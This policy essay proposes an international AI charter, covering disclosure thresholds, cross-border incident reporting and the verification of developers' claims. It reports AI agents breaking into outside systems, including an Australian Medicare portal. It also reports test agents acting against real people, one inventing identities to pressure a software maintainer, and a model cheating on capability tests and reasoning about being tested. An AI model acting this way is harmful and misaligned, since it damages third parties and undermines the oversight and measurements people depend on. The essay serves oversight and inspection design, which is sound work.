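Other famous successes have not held up when re-examined. A 2003 study credited the hygiene grades in Los Angeles restaurant windows with cutting hospital admissions for food poisoning by about a fifth. Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader revisited the case with more data in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019). They found no such effect and traced the apparent improvement to a salmonella outbreak that had inflated the earlier figures.

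All this favours writing each disclosure for a specific reader with the time and power to respond. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) describes SB 53 mainly as a way to produce evidence for future policy, which makes officials the main audience. New York has gone further and assigned its documents a reader. A new research centre at Binghamton University will help the state's oversight office review the frameworks that companies submit. The charter's safety body could review frameworks for all parties and publish a yearly comparison in a common format. If nobody uses an item for two years, the parties should drop it from the annex.

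### One model under different thresholds

Suppose a company uses 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train the model from the earlier calculation. The company has $2 billion in yearly revenue and has spent $3 billion on AI development over 36 months. Its staff and agents start using the model on 5 January, and it goes on sale in Europe and the United States on 5 April. The model does better on the agreed tests than anything the public could use a year earlier.

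| Threshold | Does it catch the model? |
|---|---|
| EU, 10²⁵ operations | Yes, at six times the line |
| California and New York, 10²⁶ operations | No, at 60% of the line |
| $500 million in revenue | The company qualifies, but both states apply this test only to developers above the computation line |
| New York's first version | Only if the company distilled the model from a larger one that met the law's definition, at a computing cost above $5 million |
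| Proposed charter | Yes: computation and spending both trigger testing, and the results trigger the full duties |

A small change in training would reverse the American result. If the company used another 5 × 10²⁵ operations for reinforcement learning, the total would be 1.1 × 10²⁶ and both state laws would apply. A company that wanted to avoid them could stop at 3.9 × 10²⁵ additional operations. Even if the laws applied, New York's summary of a January assessment would not be due until 30 April, 25 days after the model went on sale.

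Under current law, the European Commission would know that the model existed, because the company must notify it of the computation. It might not know that thousands of agents were already using the model inside the company. With the charter in force, the information would arrive in stages:

| Date | Regulators | Cleared inspectors | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 5 January | Test results and notice of internal use | Dangerous tasks and transcripts | The company's safety framework |
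| 4 February | Risk assessment for internal use | Logs, on site | Nothing new |
| 6 March | Draft system card | Access to the model before release | Nothing new |
| 5 April | Final card without redactions, and list of large datasets | Searches of the training data | System card, scores, data summary and the date internal use began |
| 30 April | First quarterly figures on internal use and AI's share of research | Records behind the figures | Nothing until the yearly figure |

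The public would learn nothing about this model for three months, a drawback of protecting unreleased work. But if one of its agents broke into a hospital's computers in February, the company's home regulator would already know that the model was in use, what it could do and whom to call.

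## Reporting serious incidents across borders

Most disclosures in the annex are scheduled, and a week's delay does a regulator little harm, but it could do great harm to a hospital with a stray AI agent in its network. Developers also have more reason to withhold an incident report than any other document, because filing one means admitting a failure and may give a prosecutor evidence. And the government that most needs the report often has no authority over the company that has to write it. Australia faced all of these problems in 2026.

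### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 OpenAI tested an internal agent by giving it a research question about public spending on medicine. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then turned to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, which administers Medicare, the country's public health insurance. It found a way to run commands on the server without a password, read parts of internal files, and created a small test file. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that the portal held only aggregated figures on healthcare use, and OpenAI found no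 evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, during a review of billions of test and training runs. The company emailed Services Australia on 10 September, at an address for public tip-offs. Nobody there noticed it for almost 36 hours. The agency confirmed the flaw on 15 September and told the national cyber-intelligence agency that day, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026). The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email.

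When Sam Altman met Australia's deputy prime minister in early September, he did not mention the breach. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules* reported that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later told a parliamentary inquiry that Altman hadn't known about it, though others in the company had. Kwon said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before giving notice, but had learned that it was better to do so with partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported that Kwon also agreed that the breach might never have become known without the company's email.

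The notice came 83 days after the breach. OpenAI took 54 days to find the breach and another 29 to tell anyone in Australia. A reporting deadline that starts at discovery can shorten only the 29-day delay.

### What existing laws count, and how fast

None of the main frontier AI laws would clearly have required OpenAI to report the breach. California's SB 53 covers "critical safety incidents", a term whose definition is set out in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025). Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but the risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring counts only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic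 risk. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that state officials concluded that even the Hugging Face attack fell below the reporting threshold.

New York's definition is largely the same. The EU's AI Act covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights. The EU's code of practice adds serious cybersecurity breaches, so it comes closest. But EU rules mostly exclude purely internal uses, and this agent was internal.

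| Regime | Deadline for the first report | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU code of practice | 2 days for disrupted infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The same |
| California SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent risks, an authority such as the police |
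| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | The state's oversight office |
| AI Kill Switch Act (US bill) | 15 days | Department of Homeland Security |
| Australia's planned standards | Not yet set | The Australian government |
| Nuclear notification convention (1986) | Immediately | States at risk and the International Atomic Energy Agency |
| US confidential aviation reporting | 10 days, to qualify for relief from penalties | NASA |

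The EU code allows less time to report a power cut than a death. This makes sense if the first report is meant to help others protect themselves, since a grid failure can spread and a death usually can't. For the Medicare breach, the code's five-day deadline would have fallen on 17 August and California's fifteen-day deadline on 27 August. But the reports would have gone to authorities in Brussels and Sacramento, and neither law requires them to warn the Australian government.

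OpenAI has asked California to go further and require monitoring of models in training or testing for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. That wording would cover Hugging Face, but lawyers could argue over whether unpublished health statistics are confidential. A charter would do better to count the intrusion itself as an incident, regardless of what the agent found.

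### Lessons from Chernobyl and from pilots

The Soviet government did not warn its neighbours when the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days later, and Moscow confirmed the accident that evening. Within five months, states negotiated the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which entered into force in October. If an accident may affect another country, a party must immediately tell that country what happened, where and when, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Each party also names a contact point to receive warnings.

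The convention's main weakness is that the country where the accident happens decides whether the release could matter to other countries. It also leaves the reporting of nuclear weapons accidents voluntary and has no penalty for failing to report. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. The IAEA asked governments about it, and none admitted to an accident. Scientists later traced the cloud to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large reprocessing plant, but Russian authorities denied that the plant was responsible. The monitoring stations did more than the treaty to reveal the release. AI has no comparable monitoring network, and Services Australia's own systems did not detect the agent at all.

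International rules require the country where an aircraft crashes to notify the countries that registered, designed and built it. AI incidents need notification in both directions between the victim's country and the developer's.

The other system collects near misses. In December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misread an approach instruction. Another airline's crew had made the same mistake weeks before and survived, but had warned only its own company's pilots. The US aviation regulator set up a reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots hesitated to report their own mistakes to the agency that could take their licences, so NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over the reports in 1976. NASA removes the names, and the regulator waives penalties for a pilot who reports within ten days, unless the violation was deliberate, was criminal or led to an accident.

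NASA has received more than two million reports. They are very useful for discovering new kinds of danger, but they can't show how common a danger is, because nobody knows how many pilots didn't report it.

California's 2025 expert report on frontier AI suggested a public registry of AI incidents similar to those in aviation and pharmaceuticals, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy*. But anonymity would protect AI companies less than it protects pilots. Hundreds of thousands of people fly aircraft in the United States, so an unnamed report could come from almost any of them, while perhaps five companies could have filed a report about an agent escaping during a huge training run.

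The aviation model therefore suits a developer's employees better than the developer itself. Luskin points out that SB 53 protects whistleblowers only if they are employees whose job involves managing the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out contractors and external auditors. A charter could let anyone who builds or tests a covered model report in confidence to the safety body. It could also require auditors to report, which an Australian parliamentary committee has recommended, according to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*.

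### An incident rule for the charter

The charter's annex could define a serious incident as any of the events below, including those during training and testing. The deadlines run from the moment anyone at the developer has reasonable grounds to suspect the event.

| Event | First notice | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm:** an AI system causes, or is about to cause, death, serious injury or disruption of an essential service | 24 hours | Home regulator, affected organisation, affected state, safety body |
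| **Intrusion or escape:** an AI system enters another organisation's systems without permission, or gets out of the environment its developer confined it to, whatever the damage | 72 hours | The same, where anyone outside is affected |
| **Near miss:** a safeguard stops either of these inside the developer's own systems | Every three months: totals, with the ten worst cases in full | Home regulator and safety body |

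The first notice need only give the time, the system affected, what the developer knows so far and a person to call. A full report would follow within 30 days. Under the skeleton charter, developers report to their own government, which then informs the others. For harm and intrusions, the developer should also send a copy directly to the affected state, because each extra office that handles a report can add days. Every party would staff a contact point around the clock.

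A reporting deadline does not limit how long an incident can go undiscovered. If an agent can reach an outside network, its developer should therefore also have to check its logs within seven days. The third column of the table below assumes that this check would have found the breach and that the charter bound OpenAI.

| Step in the Medicare case | What happened | Under the charter |
|---|---|---|
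| Agent enters the portal | 19 June | 19 June |
| OpenAI finds the breach | By 12 August | By 26 June |
| Australia receives notice | 10 September, in a public inbox | By 29 June, at the contact point |
| Cyber-intelligence agency knows | 15 September | By 29 June |
| Public learns of the breach | 24 September | Once the agency repairs the flaw, or by 27 September at the latest |

Without the log check, notice would have been due on 15 August. The public might not have learned of the breach any sooner, because the table sets the same 90-day limit on secrecy for such a breach as for dangerous test results.

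The log check is the most expensive part of the rule. The week before its executives appeared at the Australian inquiry, OpenAI said its review of possible incidents covers about 50 petabytes of data, uses around 7,000 specialised chips and costs more than $500,000 a day. Much of that cost comes from searching a backlog. Checking each week's runs as they finish should be cheaper. However, a check can find only behaviour that somebody thought to look for.

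Developers will also want to know what happens to them after they report. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging public nuisance and unfair competition. The state drew partly on OpenAI's own disclosures, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). It also accuses the company of stonewalling its investigation, so the case hardly shows that the state punishes companies for being open, but another developer's lawyers could still conclude that it is safer to disclose less.

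Australia plans to give companies that report on time some protection from penalties, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The charter could require every party to reduce fines for developers that report promptly, unless they acted recklessly or deliberately. Victims would keep their right to sue.

Australia used the breach to argue for the Call for Control, which asks for shared incident reporting, and is planning its own law without waiting for a treaty. The law would apply to every frontier company operating in the country, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) cautioned that the review behind the plan set no reporting rule or start date. A country with a smaller market would find it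 harder to impose such a duty on a foreign developer.

### How reporting would fail

Under-reporting is the most likely failure. California says OpenAI admitted to the state's attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, more than the company had made public or outside researchers had found. A safety body could estimate the gap by comparing developers' reports with incidents that victims and researchers found independently. Suppose developers report 60 intrusions in a year and outsiders find 20, of which 12 are also among the 60. Developers then reported 60% of the incidents that outsiders found. If they reported the same share of all incidents, the estimated total is 60 ÷ 0.6 = 100, and 32 were neither reported nor found. The true total is probably higher, because conspicuous incidents tend to appear on both lists.

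Too many reports can be almost as bad as too few. A separate report on each of the 21,000 agent actions that Anthropic's monitors blocked would overwhelm the safety body. The annex therefore calls for totals, with full reports only on the worst near misses. Officials could tell that too many reports were starting to come in if reports waited longer for a first reading and fewer of them led to action. In a small example of this problem, OpenAI's email to Services Australia sat unread among tips from the public.

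A report can also reveal a weakness before anyone has repaired it. Australia's home affairs minister said in November that attackers used to take about two and a half years to exploit a newly detected flaw and now take about 10 hours. Australian government auditors already give technical details to the authorities privately and leave them out of public reports, according to GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident*. The safety body should do the same, while warning other organisations that run the same software. If reports were leaking, attacks on the systems they named would rise between the report and the repair, relative to attacks on similar systems not named in any report.

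Governments may hide incidents too, especially when an agent escapes from a military laboratory or breaks into an agency with embarrassing security. It would be reasonable to question a country that has several frontier developers but has reported nothing for two years, or one that sent no notices about several intrusions that other countries traced to its networks. These signs are weaker evidence than the radioactive cloud from a nuclear accident, because an agent can route its traffic through a third country and many victims keep poor logs. A state would find it harder to hide a foreign developer's agent breaching one of its own agencies, because the developer would also report the incident to the safety body.

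## Checking whether disclosures are true

Australia learned of the Medicare breach only because OpenAI reported it. Under a charter, somebody would have to check whether such reports are true and, separately, whether each state is honouring the charter. Both checks are needed because a developer can lie to a government that has passed every law the charter requires, and a government can train an undeclared model in a military data centre while all its private companies file honest reports.

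Inspectors who check a company need to understand its models and records, and the company's home government can usually force it to cooperate. When they check a state, its intelligence service may be working to hide what they are looking for. Almost all experience with these inspections so far comes from companies that let outsiders in voluntarily.

### Documents and staff

The least intrusive method is to read a company's internal records alongside what it has published. An inspector who has the unredacted reports and the data behind them can check whether the company's conclusions follow from its own evidence. METR did this for one section of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have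 crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers of the public version would have had little basis for judging that they might have crossed it.

A company's report can't show what the company failed to find. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. It had scanned about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model did in each run. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff gathering transcripts for METR in August found a fourth incident in a set that the scan had missed. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. An inspector who read only the July statement would probably have accepted it. The charter should therefore let inspectors ask for raw records and for an account of how the company searched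 them.

Employees know which records exist and which awkward tests a company dropped. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says employees help assessors find their blind spots. To get candid answers, inspectors have to choose whom they interview and talk to them without a manager in the room.

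Interviews are better at showing inspectors where to look than at settling a question. In informal polls at Anthropic, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had answered with little thought and a speedup for one person doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported.

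Whistleblowers can reveal things inspectors didn't know to ask about, but only if they feel safe. OpenAI recently fired three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been its technical contact for outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack. The three were apparently fired over how they had shared information with outside collaborators, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Even if OpenAI had good reasons, its remaining staff are likely to be more careful about what they tell an assessor. The charter should make retaliation against anyone who talks to an inspector a breach in itself. Neither interviews nor tip-offs will uncover a secret that only two or three loyal people know, or a fault nobody at the company has noticed.

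### Testing a model from outside

An outside tester can check a developer's scores by running the tests again. Testers need a version of the model without safeguards, because the safeguards on the public version hide some of its abilities. They also need plenty of computing power, access to models that the company uses only internally, and a view of the model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a problem. In a pilot that began in February 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. One organisation can therefore examine unreleased models from several rivals, at least when they all agree to it.

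Britain's AI Security Institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release, but it depends on companies' goodwill for access (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*).

A test can prove that a model is able to do something dangerous. It is much harder to prove that a model isn't, because better instructions or more attempts might have brought the ability out. Even the measurement of ordinary skills has become unreliable. METR's usual measure is the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. When it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden information about the expected answer. METR (2026) got very different results depending on how it scored those attempts:

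| How METR treated cheating | Estimated task length | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tests measure reliably |

METR considered none of these figures robust. If the charter's capability threshold were 50 hours, the same test could put the model on either side of it. The annex would have to set the scoring rule in advance, and the safety body would have to publish the number of cheating attempts with the score. METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other models, but it relied partly on results OpenAI had supplied.

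Testing how a model will behave when nobody is watching is harder still. METR noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol often reasoned about the test environment. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model's misconduct was fairly obvious and that OpenAI had caught it. But METR wrote that it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. A clean result could then mean either that a model is safer or that it is better at hiding its misconduct.

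*Personal Statement on AI Risk*, by an OpenAI researcher, goes further and predicts that future experiments will teach us almost nothing new about how models would act if humans could not constrain them. Testers are also losing some of their ability to see how models think. The AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

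Bad test results are still informative. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an Anthropic model that had attacked real people's systems during a British test. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications didn't hold up. In replications of the test, it frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of a fault even if the model seems to believe it is in a simulation. A safety body could therefore use tests to raise an alarm, but should be very reluctant to use them to declare a model safe.

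The institute gave a similar warning in its *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), which the government published on 30 November. The institute wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The institute also wrote that developers set their own acceptable levels of risk and that outsiders often can't check whether they keep to them, according to a summary by Inc. Russia. The letter's forecasts are uncertain, and much of its data comes from the developers.

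If the letter is right, even honest inspectors might confirm that a developer applied every safeguard in its system card, yet have no way to know whether those safeguards will be enough for the next model.

### When a test causes harm

An incident at the AI Security Institute also showed that evaluators can create risks of their own. On 28 July 2026, the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a cybersecurity test. The agents being tested had begun to act against real people and organisations on the internet. The institute contained the incident within an hour of discovering it, according to ETV Bharat's *UK AI Safety Body Finds OpenAI, Anthropic Agents Breached Security Rules* (2026).

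The institute had run the challenge 122 times with seven models. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19. In the worst case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several identities to press a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and the institute has found no resulting harm.

The testers had deliberately turned off the models' cyber safeguards and given them internet access, so no model had broken out of a sealed environment. Internet access was standard in the AI Security Institute's cyber tests at the time but no longer is, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. The institute has since improved its monitoring and the isolation of its test systems (AI Security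 Institute, 2026).

The four incidents that Anthropic disclosed also involved an outside tester, a partner company that had built all the tests. A configuration error connected Claude to the open internet, although its instructions described a simulation with no internet access.

An international safety body would concentrate these dangers. It would run the most capable models without safeguards and hold confidential results from competing companies, so criminals and spies would target it. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and probed its systems in May. It believes they got no sensitive information. The charter's incident rule should bind the safety body as well as developers, and a security team independent of the testers should be able to stop any test.

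Inspectors could reduce the danger by testing models on the developer's premises and taking no copies, but the developer might then give them a tamer model than the one its staff use. A digital fingerprint helps inspectors detect this. It is a short code produced from the file of model weights by a standard calculation, and changing even one number in the file changes the code. The developer would register the code before using the model internally, and inspectors would recalculate it before each test. They would still need access to the developer's servers to confirm that its staff and customers were using the same file.

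### Assessors inside the companies

Resident assessors can watch a model during training and see how managers respond to a bad result. In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting such assessors and compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Sam Altman then promised that OpenAI would give evaluators "employee-like access".

Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. The six can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the company can't veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public. Some of Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a non-profit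 reviewing the chemical and biological part of the August Risk Report, needs approval to publish.

Giving evaluators deep access doesn't guarantee that the public will get a full account. Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a November report from a separate assessment.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months examining whether models could secretly work against their developer and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning. Transluce will spend six weeks assessing the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, which measure whether a model does what its developer intends. It may not publish results about models that are only used internally.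 Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

The assessors can see some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to and in many cases approves each member of an assessor's team. Von Arx told Boise State Public Radio that nobody has access to the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

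Under its interview terms, Apollo can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. The rule is reasonable because it keeps rumours out of reports, but it can also protect the company. Apollo may have to tell OpenAI what it heard, which could help OpenAI guess who talked. OpenAI can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, and if it refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can report the refusal.

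Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but points out that none of them provides a way to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. An inspector working under a charter would need to check this.

Critics doubt that METR can check Anthropic's disclosures either. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, that some of them have close social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that six people can't audit a frontier laboratory and that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. The criticism about staffing is persuasive. When three researchers investigated OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, they had six days on site and so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt,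 later wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details.

The criticism about independence is also fair, though METR has published findings that Anthropic had little commercial reason to want made public. Anthropic was preparing to list its shares when METR reported that the company's development had sped up sharply and that it might have crossed a warning threshold. Nobody yet knows how a company would respond to a finding that could stop a release. A public inspector should not have to depend on a company's patience, so the charter would need to change most of the current terms.

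| Term | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's assessors | Public inspector under the charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the assessors | Anthropic | OpenAI | The safety body; a developer could object to a named person, with reasons |
| What they may examine | Roughly what the company's risk teams can | An agreed topic for each organisation | Anything needed to check a disclosure |
| What they can't see | Customer data, legal advice, model architecture | Internal messages; for Apollo, also material withheld for security, technical or intellectual property reasons | Customer data and legal advice; architecture only on site, when a disclosure depends on it |
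| Publication | No veto; narrow redactions, open to public challenge | OpenAI can redact confidential information | Full report to regulators; an independent reviewer settles redactions in the public version |
| Who can end the work | Anthropic | Fixed terms, such as four months for Apollo | Neither the developer nor its home government alone |

Even with these powers, resident inspectors would miss work at an undeclared site or at a partner company. They would also receive far more material than they could read.

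### How nuclear inspectors work

Most countries have promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to make nuclear weapons, and they let the International Atomic Energy Agency check. The agency's safeguards have three steps. A state declares its nuclear material and the places that hold it. Each plant then keeps accounts, so that for any period

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

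If a plant starts with 100 kg, receives 20 kg and ships 30 kg, it should have 90 kg left. If inspectors find 88 kg, the missing 2 kg could be a measurement error, residue in the pipes or theft. Inspectors count and weigh the stock, take samples, and check the seals and cameras they installed on earlier visits. They try to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly the amount needed for one bomb, which is 8 kg for plutonium.

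This system works well for material a state has declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a large secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had been visiting. States responded with the Additional Protocol, which gives the agency more information and access to more places. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated plutonium only once, but the agency's samples indicated that it had done so several times. Inspectors asked to see two suspected waste sites, and North Korea refused.

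**Declaration** carries over to AI fairly easily. A state could list its large data centres, the chips in them and every planned training run above the charter's threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

Accounting can reveal that 8 kg of plutonium is missing from a store, but it can't reveal that someone has copied a model's weights, because copying leaves the original unchanged. The weights of a model with 500 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, take up one terabyte and fit on a portable drive. Accounting does work for advanced chips, which only a few companies can make, and for the hours those chips run.

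A data centre with 100,000 chips has 216 million chip-hours available in 90 days. Suppose the operator's records account for 200 million hours of training, customer service, repairs and idle time, which leaves 16 million unexplained. If each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations per second and achieves 40% of that in practice, one chip-hour yields about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations. The unexplained hours would be enough for a hidden training run of 2.3 × 10²⁵ operations, more than twice the charter's threshold. To rule out a hidden run at the threshold, inspectors would have to account for the centre's chip-hours to within about 3%.

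**Sampling** has no good equivalent in AI. A laboratory can find particles from plutonium work years later, but the only traces of a finished training run in the building are records that the operator can delete.

**Searching for undeclared sites** may be easier for AI, at least at the largest scale. The chips and cooling equipment in that data centre would use around 140 megawatts, enough for more than 100,000 American homes. Satellites could see its power lines and cooling plant, and suppliers could reveal its existence. But nobody can tell from the outside whether the chips are training a new model or serving customers. A state could also spread a run across several ordinary-looking sites, and a small run doesn't need a distinctive building.

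The nuclear rules for choosing inspectors resemble OpenAI's. A state can reject individual inspectors, but if repeated refusals obstruct the work, the matter goes to the agency's board. The charter could copy this, so that a developer could reject an inspector with a real conflict of interest but could not keep everyone out.

The most important difference between nuclear safeguards and an AI charter is which countries would have to accept inspection. Nuclear safeguards apply in full to states that have agreed not to have nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers choose which of their facilities to open to inspectors. Under an AI charter, inspectors would have to go to the United States and China first, because most frontier developers are there.

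The 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles is a better precedent for that. For 13 years, American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, and their Soviet and later Russian counterparts lived beside one in Utah. They checked departing vehicles big enough to carry a banned missile, without learning how the other side built its permitted missiles. The two countries had little trust in each other, but they accepted this because each got the same rights. AI inspectors have an extra difficulty because a model can leave a data centre over a network cable.

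### Watching chips and data centres

Researchers are looking for ways to learn what chips are doing without seeing the owner's secrets. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) identify six largely independent ways to verify large-scale AI work. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate devices attached to them, and three depend on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. If a state defeated one, another might still catch it. Baker and colleagues caution that much of the technology doesn't exist yet or hasn't faced a determined attack.

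Inspectors can check what a training run involved by replaying parts of it. During training, the developer saves regular snapshots of the model and gives inspectors a digital fingerprint of each. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the model but lets inspectors detect any later change to the snapshot. Inspectors then pick some segments of the run at random. For each, they start from the saved snapshot, repeat the training on a computer that both sides trust, and compare the result with the next snapshot.

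If the developer falsified a fraction *f* of the segments and inspectors check *k* of them, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ.

If 2% of a run's segments were false, replaying 150 segments chosen at random would give inspectors about a 95% chance of catching at least one false segment. For a run of 10,000 segments, this would take only 1.5% of the original computation. The calculation assumes that a replay always exposes a false segment. But two honest runs on different chips differ slightly because of rounding, so inspectors have to allow some tolerance, and a cheat could try to keep false segments within it.

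A replay confirms that a declared run took place as described, but it can't rule out other runs. Inspectors would have to combine it with chip-hour accounting and use monitors that can distinguish different kinds of work. This is getting harder because a model generates huge numbers of attempts at practice tasks during reinforcement learning, and the monitoring data from this looks a lot like the data from answering customers.

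Governments will also worry that a monitoring chip could help a foreign intelligence service, or that one that can be switched off remotely could be used as a weapon. Rival states would both need to examine the design and take apart devices chosen at random. Replaying segments of a declared run needs no new chip and could start on a company's premises much sooner, though rival states would still have to agree on a computer they both trusted.

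### Is verification impossible?

Inspectors could check many of the charter's claims now if they had access. Sceptics argue that states can't verify an AI agreement because software is easy to copy and hide, and they are right about some of the claims.

| Claim | Can inspectors check it? | How, or why not |
|---|---|---|
| The developer filed its documents on time | Today | Dated records |
| The published scores match the tests | Today | Repeat the tests on the fingerprinted model |
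| The developer reported every incident it knew of | Today, imperfectly | Raw records, interviews and reports from victims |
| A country has declared its largest data centres | Today, for the most part | Satellite images, power use and chip sales |
| A rival state's declared training run happened as described | Needs research | Replays on a computer that both sides trust |
| A declared data centre hosted no secret training run | Needs research | Accurate chip-hour accounts and monitors that resist tampering |
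| The model behaves the same when nobody is watching | Needs research, and may never be certain | Models recognise tests |
| Nobody holds a secret copy of the weights | Probably never | Copying can leave no trace |
| No small group is training a dangerous model in secret | Probably never | A small run looks like ordinary computing |

A charter should set binding limits only on things that inspectors can check. For everything else, a named official should sign a statement and be liable to punishment if it turns out to be false. The agreement as a whole should not depend on knowing that no secret copy of a model exists.

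Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's report about the Hugging Face attack, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that developers' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. She wants outside investigators to focus on producing new evidence and to publish as much of it as they can. Companies could then learn from one another's methods, and independent scientists could judge how good the evaluators were.

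This describes the present well, and it affects how a safety body should divide its time. The charter's standard forms would turn some vague claims into precise figures, such as the number of blocked actions and the share of agents under monitoring. There is no agreed measure of whether a model might try to escape human control, so inspectors would have to work more like researchers on that question. Publishing all their evidence would conflict with trade secret protection, but sharing it all with the other parties' cleared inspectors would at least let one team check another's judgement.

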